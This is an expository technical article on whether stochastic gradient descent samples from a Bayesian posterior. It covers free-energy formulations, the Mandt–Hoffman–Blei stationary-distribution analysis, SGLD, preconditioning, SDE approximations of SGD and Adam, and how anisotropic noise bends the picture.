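# Stochastic gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

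## What does it mean to say that SGD samples from a distribution instead of finding a minimum?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the parameters fit the training data. SGD starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each of which tends to lower the loss. Textbooks therefore class it as an optimization algorithm, a method for finding a minimum of the loss.

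Since about 2011, researchers have also described training with SGD as something close to a random draw from a probability distribution over parameters, with the randomness coming from errors in SGD's steps. The distribution they usually have in mind is the Bayesian posterior, which weights every setting of the parameters by how plausible it is given the data. The statement that SGD is approximately Bayesian covers at least three different claims, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

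### From a loss to a posterior

Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $N$ for the number of training examples and $\ell_n(\theta)$ for the loss on example $n$. The training loss is the average

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\theta).$$

Its exact gradient requires a pass through all $N$ examples. SGD uses a minibatch instead, a random subset of $B$ examples, and takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\hat g(\theta_t),$$

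where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the average loss on the minibatch and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. On average $\hat g$ equals the full gradient. On any single step it misses by some amount, and this error is the gradient noise.

If the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks on a suitable schedule, the noise averages out and the parameters settle at a minimum, possibly only a local one. With a constant $\eta$, SGD moves toward an optimum and then "bounces around its vicinity" indefinitely (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*). After long enough, the distribution of the positions it visits stops changing. This is the stationary distribution of the process.

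Bayesian inference starts somewhere else. A prior $p(\theta)$ gives each setting of the parameters a weight before any data come in. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the model, with those parameters, assigns to the data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result to get the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator, the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

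The two pictures meet once one takes a logarithm. For a classifier the usual loss on an example is the cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision $\lambda$ (precision is one over the variance). Then, as Smith and Le (2017) set out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*,

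$$-\log p(\theta\mid D)=\underbrace{\sum_{n}\ell_n(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{C(\theta)}+\text{constant}.$$

The squared term is weight decay, the common penalty whose gradient pulls every weight a little toward zero at each step. So anyone who trains a classifier with cross-entropy and weight decay is already descending a negative log-posterior, whether or not they think of it that way. (Most code works with the average, $C/N$, so the weight-decay coefficient there is $\lambda/N$ and the posterior is the exponential of minus $N$ times the training objective. The factor of $N$ is easy to lose.)

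The minimum of $C$ is the single point where the posterior is highest, called the maximum-a-posteriori estimate. Full Bayesian inference uses the whole posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-C(\theta)}$, and averages predictions over it.

The posterior's peak can lie in a region that holds little of its mass. For example, a model with one parameter might have two well-separated minima, a narrow one with $C=0$ and second derivative 400, and a wide one with $C=1$ and second derivative 4. If $C$ is approximated by a parabola near each minimum, the posterior mass around it is proportional to $e^{-C}$ divided by the square root of the second derivative. That gives 0.050 for the narrow minimum and 0.184 for the wide one, so the wide basin holds 79 percent of the posterior even though its minimum is higher. Smith and Le call the width term the Occam factor, which is roughly the fraction of the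 prior's parameter space that is consistent with the data. An exact posterior sampler would land in a basin with probability proportional to its mass, which depends on the basin's width as well as its depth.

Temperature enters through physics. The Langevin equation,

$$d\theta=-\nabla C(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

describes a particle that slides downhill on $C$ while fresh Gaussian noise $dW$, equally strong in every direction, knocks it about. In the long run the particle visits $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-C(\theta)/T}$. At $T=1$ this is the posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen it toward the minimum and higher ones flatten it. (A tempered posterior, in the usual definition, divides only the log-likelihood by $T$ and leaves the prior alone. The Langevin formula divides the weight-decay term as well, and the two agree at $T=1$.)

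Like a Langevin equation, SGD combines a downhill drift with noise. Smith and Le state that, in the limit of small steps, SGD would follow a Langevin equation with a temperature proportional to $\eta N/B$ if the gradient noise had the same covariance at every $\theta$ and equal strength in every direction. They add that minibatch noise does not have equal strength in every direction. Much of the later argument is about how much this matters.

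### A score for distributions

One can state the difference between a best point and a best distribution exactly, with two standard quantities. The entropy $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ measures how spread out a distribution $q$ is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p)]$ measures how far $q$ departs from $p$, and is zero only when they coincide. Let $U(\theta)$ be the total negative log-likelihood of the data. The free-energy functional assigns to each distribution $q$ over parameters the number

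$$F(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[U(\theta)]+T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

with $p$ the prior. A distribution scores well if it puts its weight on settings with low loss and does not stray far from the prior in doing so. Physicists write expected energy minus $T H(q)$, with no prior. With a uniform prior over a bounded region the two forms differ only by a constant, and at $T=1$ they also agree up to a constant for a Gaussian prior, provided the energy includes the weight-decay term.

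Suppose a model has two possible settings with equal prior weight and total losses of 0 and 2 nats (the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms). At $T=1$, their posterior weights are in the ratio $1:e^{-2}$.

| Weights on (better, worse) | Expected loss | KL from the prior | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, (0.88, 0.12) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Better setting only, (1, 0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
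| Prior, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Putting all the weight on the best setting does not give the best distribution, because moving 12 percent of the weight to the worse setting raises the average loss by 0.24 nats but lowers the divergence by 0.36 nats.

Nothing here depends on there being only two settings. Let $q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(\theta)e^{-U(\theta)/T}$, and $Z$ the constant that normalizes it. Substituting into the definition gives

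$$F(q)=T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)-T\log Z.$$

The last term does not involve $q$, so $F$ is lowest exactly at $q^*$, the tempered posterior. Inference is therefore also an optimization, over distributions instead of points. At $T=1$ the minimum of $F$ is $-\log p(D)$, the Bayesian free energy, which is 0.57 in the example.

Ordinary minimization is the limit as the temperature $T$ goes to zero. In the example, the best distribution at $T=0.5$ already puts 98 percent of its weight on the better setting, and a point mass there scores only 0.009 worse. With continuous parameters, a point mass scores infinitely worse at any positive temperature, because its KL divergence from a smooth prior is infinite.

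A training run produces one $\theta$, as does a single draw from a posterior, so nobody can tell from one trained network whether it came from a minimizer or a sampler. $F$ also assigns no value to a single network. To say that SGD samples, one therefore has to say what $q$ is a distribution over.

### Three claims under one slogan

The claim is that if SGD runs for long enough at a constant learning rate, a histogram of the parameters recorded at every step of that one run will resemble the posterior. The evidence comes from small models whose posterior is available for comparison. Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that gives the best match, and show that for linear and logistic regression the distribution of the recorded parameters is close to the true posterior, and closest when the step size can differ between directions.

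The teaching notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* contain a simulation that is easy to picture. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, with 200 data points, minibatches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. Over 200,000 steps SGD traces a cloud that sits on the posterior's contours. A second simulation fits a mixture of two normal distributions, with parameters $a$ (the weight of the second component) and $b$ (its centre). When either is zero the other has no effect, so the loss is flat along whole lines and no parabola describes it well. There the cloud and the posterior differ visibly in shape. The averages are more interesting than that verdict suggests. SGD's average position is $(a,b)=(0.31,0.20)$, the posterior mean is $(0.34,0.24)$ and the minimum of the loss is at $(0.49,0.14)$. The run is centred closer to the posterior's mean than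 to the minimum. What fails badly is the Gaussian theory that predicts a cloud around the minimum. (The notes also find its predicted variances ten times too large, but their formula omits the learning rate; putting back the factor of 0.1 removes most of that discrepancy and leaves the wrong centre and orientation.)

For neural networks, the long-run claim looks weaker. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data). The weights stayed correlated with their values from far earlier in the run, and their movement had slow periodic components, neither of which simple random motion around a minimum would produce. These results undercut the Langevin picture that made the claim plausible, but they don't refute the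 claim, because the weights could circulate and still have the posterior as their long-run distribution.

According to the many-runs claim, if many training runs start from independent random points and each stops in the ordinary way, their end points resemble posterior samples. This would follow from the long-run claim if each run were infinitely long. But the time SGD needs to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so a run of realistic length explores only its own neighbourhood and doesn't show how often other runs end up elsewhere.

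Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested a version of this claim directly. For each setup, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks on a two-class problem and stopped each at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. They then counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared and compared the counts with an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. The two correlate strongly, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size. However, the test compares functions rather than the parameters that produce them, and no run gets near a stationary distribution. Gradient descent without gradient noise could in principle pass the test, since the random starting points alone would produce a variety of functions.

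The free-energy claim is that training lowers $F$ or comes to rest where $F$ is lowest. Here $q$ is the distribution of $\theta$ at a given time across all possible runs. Most of the support for this claim is mathematical. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that, under certain assumptions, a continuous-time version of SGD steadily lowers a functional of this kind. Its energy term is an implicit potential, which equals the training loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) contains a related proof for networks whose output does not change when all their weights grow by a common factor. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesizes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimizes expected training loss minus temperature times entropy, with a temperature that rises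 with the learning rate. It tests this experimentally by measuring the loss and estimating the entropy over a range of learning rates.

SGD need not be Bayesian even if the free-energy claim is true. Matching the posterior requires a temperature of 1, but in these results the learning rate and batch size help set the temperature, so it can take other values. If the implicit potential differs from the loss, the distribution with the lowest free energy would also differ from the posterior.

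### Where the idea came from

The modern line of work begins with SGLD, an algorithm designed to sample. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced the method, which adds Gaussian noise to each SGD step and gradually shrinks the step size. The variance of the added noise is proportional to the step size, while the variance from minibatch error is proportional to the square of the step size. As the steps shrink, the added noise therefore dominates the minibatch noise, and the iterates converge to samples from the true posterior. However, small steps make the sampler slow to explore the posterior.

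In *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016) proposed a method of approximate Bayesian inference that takes little computation and adds no noise to SGD. The method tunes plain SGD so that its own noise produces a stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Their analysis, which they extended in 2017, holds only near a single minimum.

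Smith and Le used the idea to explain why small minibatches often produce networks that do better on new data. If noise pushes SGD toward wide minima with high Bayesian evidence, there should be a best amount of noise, and so a best batch size proportional to the learning rate. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 images of digits, the best batch size did track the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size is the quantity that matters. It is weaker evidence that SGD samples from a posterior, because any account in which noise helps up to a point would predict the same scaling.

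Later work focused less on the noise. Mingard and colleagues used function counting to argue that the explanation lies in the prior, because random parameters produce some functions enormously more often than others and training largely inherits that bias. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies the posterior in models with degenerate minima, like those of the mixture above. Its theorems show that with more data the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate of the optimal solutions, as measured by the learning coefficient. These theorems are about Bayesian learners, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) still lists as an open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

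## When does SGD with a constant learning rate sample from the posterior?

The claim that one long run of SGD samples from the posterior rests mainly on a derivation by Mandt and colleagues. They use four approximations to reduce SGD near a minimum to a random process with a known stationary distribution. That distribution equals the posterior if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate has one particular value. Otherwise, plain SGD samples from a distribution with the wrong shape and needs a correction. The approximations are good for small regression models, but all four are doubtful for deep networks, some more than others.

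### From noisy steps to a Gaussian cloud

Let $C(\theta)$ be the covariance of the gradient on a single random training example:

$$C(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\nabla\ell_n(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\big)\big(\nabla\ell_n(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\big)^{\top}.$$

If a minibatch consists of $B$ independent draws, the error in its average gradient has covariance $C/B$. By the central limit theorem this error is roughly Gaussian when $B$ is large, and the derivation treats it as exactly Gaussian. It also treats $C$ as constant, on the grounds that SGD with a small learning rate stays in a region where $C$ hardly varies. One step of SGD is then

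$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt B}\,C^{1/2}z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers.

The next approximation replaces the steps by continuous motion. Over $k$ steps the downhill moves add up to about $\eta k$ times the gradient. The noise is independent from step to step, so its variances add up, to $\eta^2 kC/B$. If one measures time by the accumulated learning rate $\eta k$, then in one unit of time the drift moves the parameters by one gradient and the noise contributes a covariance of $(\eta/B)C$. This gives the usual stochastic differential equation (SDE) for SGD:

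$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\,C^{1/2}\,dW.$$

(The 2016 paper by Mandt and colleagues uses this form. Their 2017 paper counts time in steps, which multiplies the drift by $\eta$ and the noise by $\sqrt\eta$ and leaves the stationary distribution alone.)

The last approximation is that the loss is quadratic over the region that SGD visits. Put the minimum at $\theta=0$ and write $L(\theta)=\frac12\theta^\top A\theta$, where $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and curves upward in every direction. The SDE becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull proportional to the displacement works against constant noise. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. To find the covariance $\Sigma$, consider a short time $dt$. The pull shrinks the covariance by $(A\Sigma+\Sigma A)\,dt$ and the noise adds $(\eta/B)\,C\,dt$. The two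 balance when

$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

With a single parameter of curvature $a$ and noise variance $c$, the variance of the cloud is $\eta c/(2Ba)$.

### The learning rate that comes closest

Suppose $L$ includes the weight-decay term divided by $N$, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL(\theta)}$. Near the minimum, the posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance $A^{-1}/N$. With one parameter, its variance is $1/(Na)$. SGD's variance is also inversely proportional to $a$, so the two variances are equal when $\eta=2B/(Nc)$, whatever the curvature.

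In several dimensions, suppose for simplicity that $A$ and $C$ have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $a_i$ and $c_i$. SGD's variance in direction $i$, divided by the posterior's, is

$$r_i=\frac{\eta N c_i}{2B}.$$

One can read $r_i$ as SGD's effective temperature in that direction. A single learning rate can set every $r_i$ to 1 only if all the $c_i$ are equal, meaning the noise is isotropic. This is true however elongated the valley of the loss is.

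If the $c_i$ differ, the learning rate has to be a compromise. The KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is $\frac12\sum_i(r_i-1-\log r_i)$, and it is smallest when the $r_i$ average to 1. With $d$ parameters, this means

$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}C},$$

where the trace $\operatorname{Tr}C$ is the sum of the gradient variances of all the parameters. Mandt and colleagues, who write $\epsilon$ for $\eta$ and $S$ for $B$, prove this without assuming shared eigenvectors. Taking the trace of the balance equation gives $\operatorname{Tr}(A\Sigma)=\eta\operatorname{Tr}C/(2B)$, and the only other part of the divergence that varies with $\eta$ is $-\frac d2\log\eta$.

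Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, widens the distribution of SGD iterates without changing its shape. If each step keeps a fraction $1-\mu$ of the previous one, the covariance $\Sigma$ grows by a factor of $1/\mu$. At the common setting $1-\mu = 0.9$, $\Sigma$ is ten times larger, so the learning rate that best matches the posterior is ten times smaller than without momentum.

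A two-parameter example shows how large the remaining error can be. Let $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ and $C=A$, with $N=1000$ and $B=10$. The optimal learning rate is then $\eta^*=40/11000\approx0.0036$. The posterior's variance is 0.001 in the flat direction and 0.0001 in the steep one, but SGD's variance is about 0.00018 in both. This is less than a fifth of the posterior's variance in the flat direction and almost twice its variance in the steep one. The KL divergence is about 0.55 nats.

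The best learning rate also depends on which way the KL divergence is taken. The divergence from the posterior to SGD's distribution penalizes SGD's distribution more heavily for being too narrow. Minimizing it in the example gives a learning rate of 0.011, three times larger, and a variance of 0.00055 in both directions. Mandt and colleagues can solve this version only when $A$ and $\Sigma$ commute, which is one reason they use the reverse divergence.

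### Why a correct model gives a round cloud

Setting $C=A$ in the example was not arbitrary. Suppose the model is well specified, meaning that the data really do come from $p(x\mid\theta_0)$ for some $\theta_0$. For every $\theta$ the probabilities $p(x\mid\theta)$ integrate to one. Differentiating that fact twice, with $\ell=-\log p(x\mid\theta)$ and averages taken over the model's own distribution, gives

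$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\ell].$$

Both sides equal the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameters. The average gradient is zero at the minimum, so with plenty of data the left side is close to $C$. The right side is close to $A$.

Putting $C=A$ into the balance equation gives $\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{2B}I$, with $I$ the identity matrix. So when the statistical model is right, the cloud is round whatever the shape of the posterior, and plain SGD loses all information about which parameters the data pin down. (The function whose Gibbs distribution this is, the implicit potential, is a round bowl even where the loss is a narrow valley.)

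This affects how much one can conclude from the simulation of a normal distribution in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, where the SGD iterates lined up with the posterior's contours. The notes attribute the match to SGD sampling $e^{-L/T}$ with $T=\eta/(2B)$, but that does not follow when $C=A$, which they also assume. The match looks good because the model's curvatures for the mean and the log of the spread are only 1 and 2, so even a round distribution is close to the posterior. With curvatures of 1 and 100, the same experiment would have shown an obvious mismatch.

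### Correcting the shape

Instead of one learning rate, SGD can multiply the gradient by a matrix $H$, called a preconditioner. Mandt and colleagues show that the best choice is

$$H^*=\frac{2B}{N}\,C^{-1}.$$

The balance equation becomes $HA\Sigma+\Sigma AH=\frac1B HCH$. When $H=H^*$, setting $\Sigma=A^{-1}/N$ makes both sides equal $2H^*/N$, so the stationary distribution is exactly the posterior. Noisy directions get small steps, and the temperature is 1 in every direction. One can estimate $C$ during the run by comparing the gradient on one example with the gradient on its whole minibatch. But $C$ has $d^2$ entries, so using the full matrix is impractical for any large network. The practical version keeps only the diagonal of $C$, and then the match is exact only if $C$ is itself diagonal.

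Averaging successive positions is a repair that takes less computation. A position in a direction with curvature $a$ takes about $1/(\eta a)$ steps to decorrelate, so averaging reduces the variance less in flat directions. When $C=A$, the mean of $N/B$ successive positions, one pass's worth of data, therefore has a covariance close to $A^{-1}/N$. The window must be much longer than the slowest decorrelation time. Because stability also requires $\eta$ to be below 2 divided by the largest curvature, $N/B$ must be large compared with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. On artificial data from a linear model with 10 features and 10,000 examples, Mandt and colleagues found that such averages closely reproduced the posterior covariance. The method yields one independent sample per pass, and they argue that under the same assumptions no sampler based on stochastic gradients can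 do better. The method also assumes that minibatches are drawn independently. Most training code instead shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass, which makes the errors within a pass nearly cancel, so the averages would spread far less than the posterior does.

SGLD, the sampler of Welling and Teh, adds noise of its own. Its update can take the form

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\hat g(\theta_t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\,z_t.$$

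The added noise is isotropic and has the right strength for temperature 1. Repeating the balance argument gives

$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{2}{N}I+\frac{\eta}{B}C.$$

Without the last term, the solution would be the posterior covariance. The term adds the covariance that plain SGD would have at the same learning rate, so SGLD's distribution is wider than the posterior at any finite step size. (Mandt and colleagues print a smaller coefficient on $C$ than their update rule implies; the equation above follows from the rule.) Shrinking $\eta$ reduces the excess proportionally, but the sampler's position then takes proportionally more steps to decorrelate. In the example, this takes about 275 steps in the flat direction at $\eta=0.0036$ and 2,750 at $\eta=0.00036$.

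For the two-parameter example, the continuous-time formulas give the following values.

| Method | Variance, flat direction (×10⁻³) | Variance, steep direction (×10⁻³) | KL to posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SGD at $\eta^*$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| SGD, steps divided by noise variance | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SGD, steps divided by the square root of noise variance | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
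| SGLD, $\eta=0.0036$ | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| SGLD, $\eta=0.00036$ | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Averages of 100 SGD positions, $\eta=0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The table includes the square-root row because popular optimizers such as RMSprop and Adam divide by roughly that quantity. This brings the distribution of their iterates only partway to the posterior's shape.

### Tests on small regressions

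Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three public datasets. They fitted linear regression to wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression to skin colours (245,057 examples, 3 features). The observed covariance of SGD's positions agreed well with the balance equation. To measure how far the distribution of these positions was from the posterior, they fitted a Gaussian to the positions and compared it with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

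| KL divergence (nats) | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD at $\eta^*$ | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

(Black-box variational inference fits a simple Gaussian to the posterior by gradient descent.)

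The full preconditioner behaves as the theory predicts, and the authors conclude that getting this matrix right matters more than adding noise. That seems fair, although they ran SGLD at the largest stable learning rate, where its excess width is greatest. Plain SGD does far worse than the phrase "approximate Bayesian inference" in the title suggests. On two of the three datasets, it is much further from the posterior than SGLD.

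The large divergences are also hard to reconcile with the theory. At $\eta^*$ the divergence should be $-\frac12\sum_i\log r_i$, so to reach 1,000 nats with about eight parameters, the variances would have to be too small by factors of around $e^{250}$. A diagonal preconditioner should also never do worse than a single learning rate, which is a special case of it, but it does on the skin data. Perhaps the table reports the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that $\eta^*$ minimizes. Otherwise, some of the runs were far from the predicted distribution. In either case, the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the divergences.

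### When the continuous-time equation tracks SGD

These regressions have a single minimum, at most a dozen parameters and hundreds of examples per parameter. In deep networks, researchers have examined the continuous-time limit more closely than the other approximations.

For a quadratic loss, one can compute the error exactly. The discrete algorithm's variance is $\eta c/(2Ba)$ times $1/(1-\eta a/2)$. In the two-parameter example, the second factor is 1.02 in the steep direction. It reaches 2 at $\eta a=1$, and SGD diverges at $\eta a=2$. When $C=A$, SGD is therefore stable at $\eta^*$ only if the largest curvature is less than $N/B$ times the average curvature. A network with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones can violate this condition, and then no stable learning rate gives plain SGD a high enough average temperature to match the posterior.

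For general losses, Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that the SDE is a weak approximation of SGD. This means that, for any suitably smooth function of the parameters, the average over SGD runs and the average over solutions of the SDE differ by at most a constant times $\eta$, up to a fixed time. The guarantee does not cover individual paths. The theorem is of limited help here because a stationary distribution concerns unlimited time. The noise term in the SDE also vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero, so an equation without noise can satisfy the same bound. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that the simplest model that meets the formal definition is plain gradient flow, which comes to rest at a minimum with no spread around it.

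What one needs to know is whether SGD at a practical learning rate behaves like the SDE with that same learning rate in its noise term. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to test this. Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny step. Their method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), instead takes $l$ steps of size $\eta/l$ for each SGD step. Each small step combines the gradients of two independent minibatches with weights

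$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}.$$

The weights sum to one, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Their squares sum to $l$, so the noise covariance grows by a factor of $l$, which exactly offsets the averaging from taking more, smaller steps. The method is SGD at $l=1$ and converges to the SDE as $l$ grows. If the training curves stay the same as $l$ increases, the SDE tracks SGD.

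On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, a 32-layer residual network passed the test with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8. It failed with batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, because the SVAG curves converged to something other than SGD. The ratio $\eta/B$ is the same in both cases, so the SDE is identical and only SGD has changed.

Li and colleagues trace the failure to the size of the gradient relative to its noise. Both the noise and the full gradient contribute to the mean squared length of an SGD step, but the SDE leaves out the gradient's contribution. For networks with normalization layers, which make the output insensitive to the overall scale of the weights, they prove a necessary condition for the weight norm, gradient norm and noise level of SGD and the SDE to agree within a factor of $\sqrt2$. Once training has levelled off, the total noise variance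 must be at least as large as the squared gradient. They also use measurements from one small-batch run to predict, fairly accurately, the batch size at which scaling the learning rate with the batch size would stop working.

They also give an example in which SGD follows this linear scaling rule at every batch size but never behaves like the SDE. The scaling that Smith and Le found is therefore weak evidence even for the SDE.

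Most large networks are trained with Adam, for which the limit is different. Adam divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical gradient size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives an SDE for the case where noise dominates the gradient. The typical size is then the noise level $\sigma$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$. After $k$ steps, the drift is proportional to $k\eta/\sigma$ and the variance to $k\eta^2$. To keep both fixed as the batch grows, $\eta$ must rise as $\sqrt B$ and the number of steps must fall as $1/B$. Each step therefore counts as $\eta^2$ units of time, whereas an SGD step counts as $\eta$.

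A version of SVAG for Adam tracked the real algorithm on CIFAR-10. In larger runs with the square-root rule, small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 percentage points of test accuracy for vision models, and by at most 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for language models. When the gradient dominates the noise, Malladi and colleagues show in a simple example that no such SDE exists. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) finds a range of limits that depend on how Adam's other settings scale with the learning rate, and only one end of the range agrees with the square-root rule. There is good evidence, then, that an SDE can describe Adam in practice, but its noise has the square-root form from the table above, and its stationary distribution is not the posterior even in the ideal quadratic case.

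A constant learning rate is an idealization, since practitioners usually lower it during training. Current theory allows for the change by letting the noise strength $\eta/B$ vary with time, as *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) does. A run whose learning rate decays toward zero ends with a temperature near zero, whatever distribution it was sampling earlier.

### Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss

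The Gaussian assumption has caused more dispute than it probably deserves. Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban reported in 2019 that gradient noise in neural networks is heavy-tailed, with occasional errors far larger than a Gaussian would produce. Li and colleagues prove that the method used to measure the tails can classify a multidimensional Gaussian as heavy-tailed, and Malladi and colleagues consider the question open.

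Li and colleagues tested the effect of the noise more directly by training a network on CIFAR-10 with full gradient descent plus Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as minibatch noise. The network reached 89.3 percent test accuracy, compared with 89.4 for SGD and 75.5 for gradient descent without noise. The noise therefore mattered a great deal for accuracy, but its shape beyond the covariance hardly mattered. The experiment is weaker evidence about the tails of the stationary distribution, because test accuracy barely reflects them.

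The quadratic loss is a worse approximation. The derivation needs the loss to curve upward in every direction, but networks typically have degenerate minima, from which the parameters can move in some directions without raising the loss. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has no restoring pull in those directions, so any noise there would make it wander without limit. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reviews work showing that on a continuous set of minima, SGD instead keeps lowering the trace of the Hessian until it reaches the flattest part. This drift comes from noise that changes with position, whereas the derivation assumes the noise is constant.

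### Noise that varies and vanishes

In a deep network, the most harmful assumption is that $C$ is constant and has full rank. Even in linear regression this holds only approximately, because $C$ depends quadratically on the parameters. With a squared-error loss, the gradient on an example is the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output, so the gradient noise shrinks as the fit improves.

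*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) models this by making the noise strength proportional to the current training loss. When simulated with steps a tenth the size of SGD's, the resulting SDE qualitatively reproduced how the training loss, the test loss and two measures of feature simplicity changed during training. The constant of proportionality was chosen separately for each setting. If a network without weight decay fits every example exactly, $C$ is zero at the minimum and SGD can stop there, even though the posterior still has nonzero width.

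Even where the noise persists, it may not act in every direction. $C$ is computed from $N$ deviations that sum to zero, so its rank is at most $N-1$, and a network with more parameters than training examples has directions with no gradient noise. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) stresses that on a finite dataset the noise is strongly degenerate in this way, and that a model of SGD has to reproduce its shape. When $C$ is singular, the inverse $C^{-1}$ in the ideal preconditioner does not exist. Mandt and colleagues assume that $C$ has full rank and suggest adding a little isotropic noise to guarantee it, which makes the algorithm somewhat more like SGLD.

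If a direction in parameter space affects none of the network's outputs on the training data, the posterior in that direction is as wide as the prior. Weight decay pulls SGD toward zero in that direction but adds no noise, because the penalty is the same for every example. SGD's distribution therefore has zero variance where the data leave the most uncertainty, and its KL divergence to the posterior is infinite at every learning rate.

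## What does SGD minimize when its noise differs between directions?

SGD with anisotropic noise usually settles into some distribution, but not the posterior. With isotropic noise of constant strength, the distribution SGD settles into depends on the parameters through the loss. With other noise, a different function of the parameters generally takes the place of the loss, and in some models with the symmetries of real networks, no such function exists.

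### How a cloud of runs moves

Imagine a very large number of training runs at the same learning rate, each one a point in parameter space. Let $\rho(\theta,t)$ be the density of these points near $\theta$ at time $t$. Each run moves at random, but the density changes in a deterministic way, which the Fokker–Planck equation describes. For the continuous-time model of SGD, with $T=\eta/(2B)$, it is

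$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot J,\qquad J=-\rho\,\nabla L-T\,\nabla\cdot(C\rho).$$

The vector $J$ is the probability current, the rate and direction of the flow of runs past a point. Its first term moves runs downhill. The second term, whose $i$-th component is $-T\sum_j\partial(C_{ij}\rho)/\partial\theta_j$, is diffusion, which causes a net movement of runs away from places where runs are dense or the noise is large. The divergence $\nabla\cdot J$ is the net outflow from a point, so by the first equation, the density falls wherever more runs leave than arrive.

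In a stationary distribution, the net outflow is zero everywhere. This can happen in two ways. The downhill flow and the diffusion may cancel at every point, so that the current itself is zero, which physicists call detailed balance, or equilibrium. Or the runs may keep circulating, like stirred water in a cup, which moves while its level stays the same.

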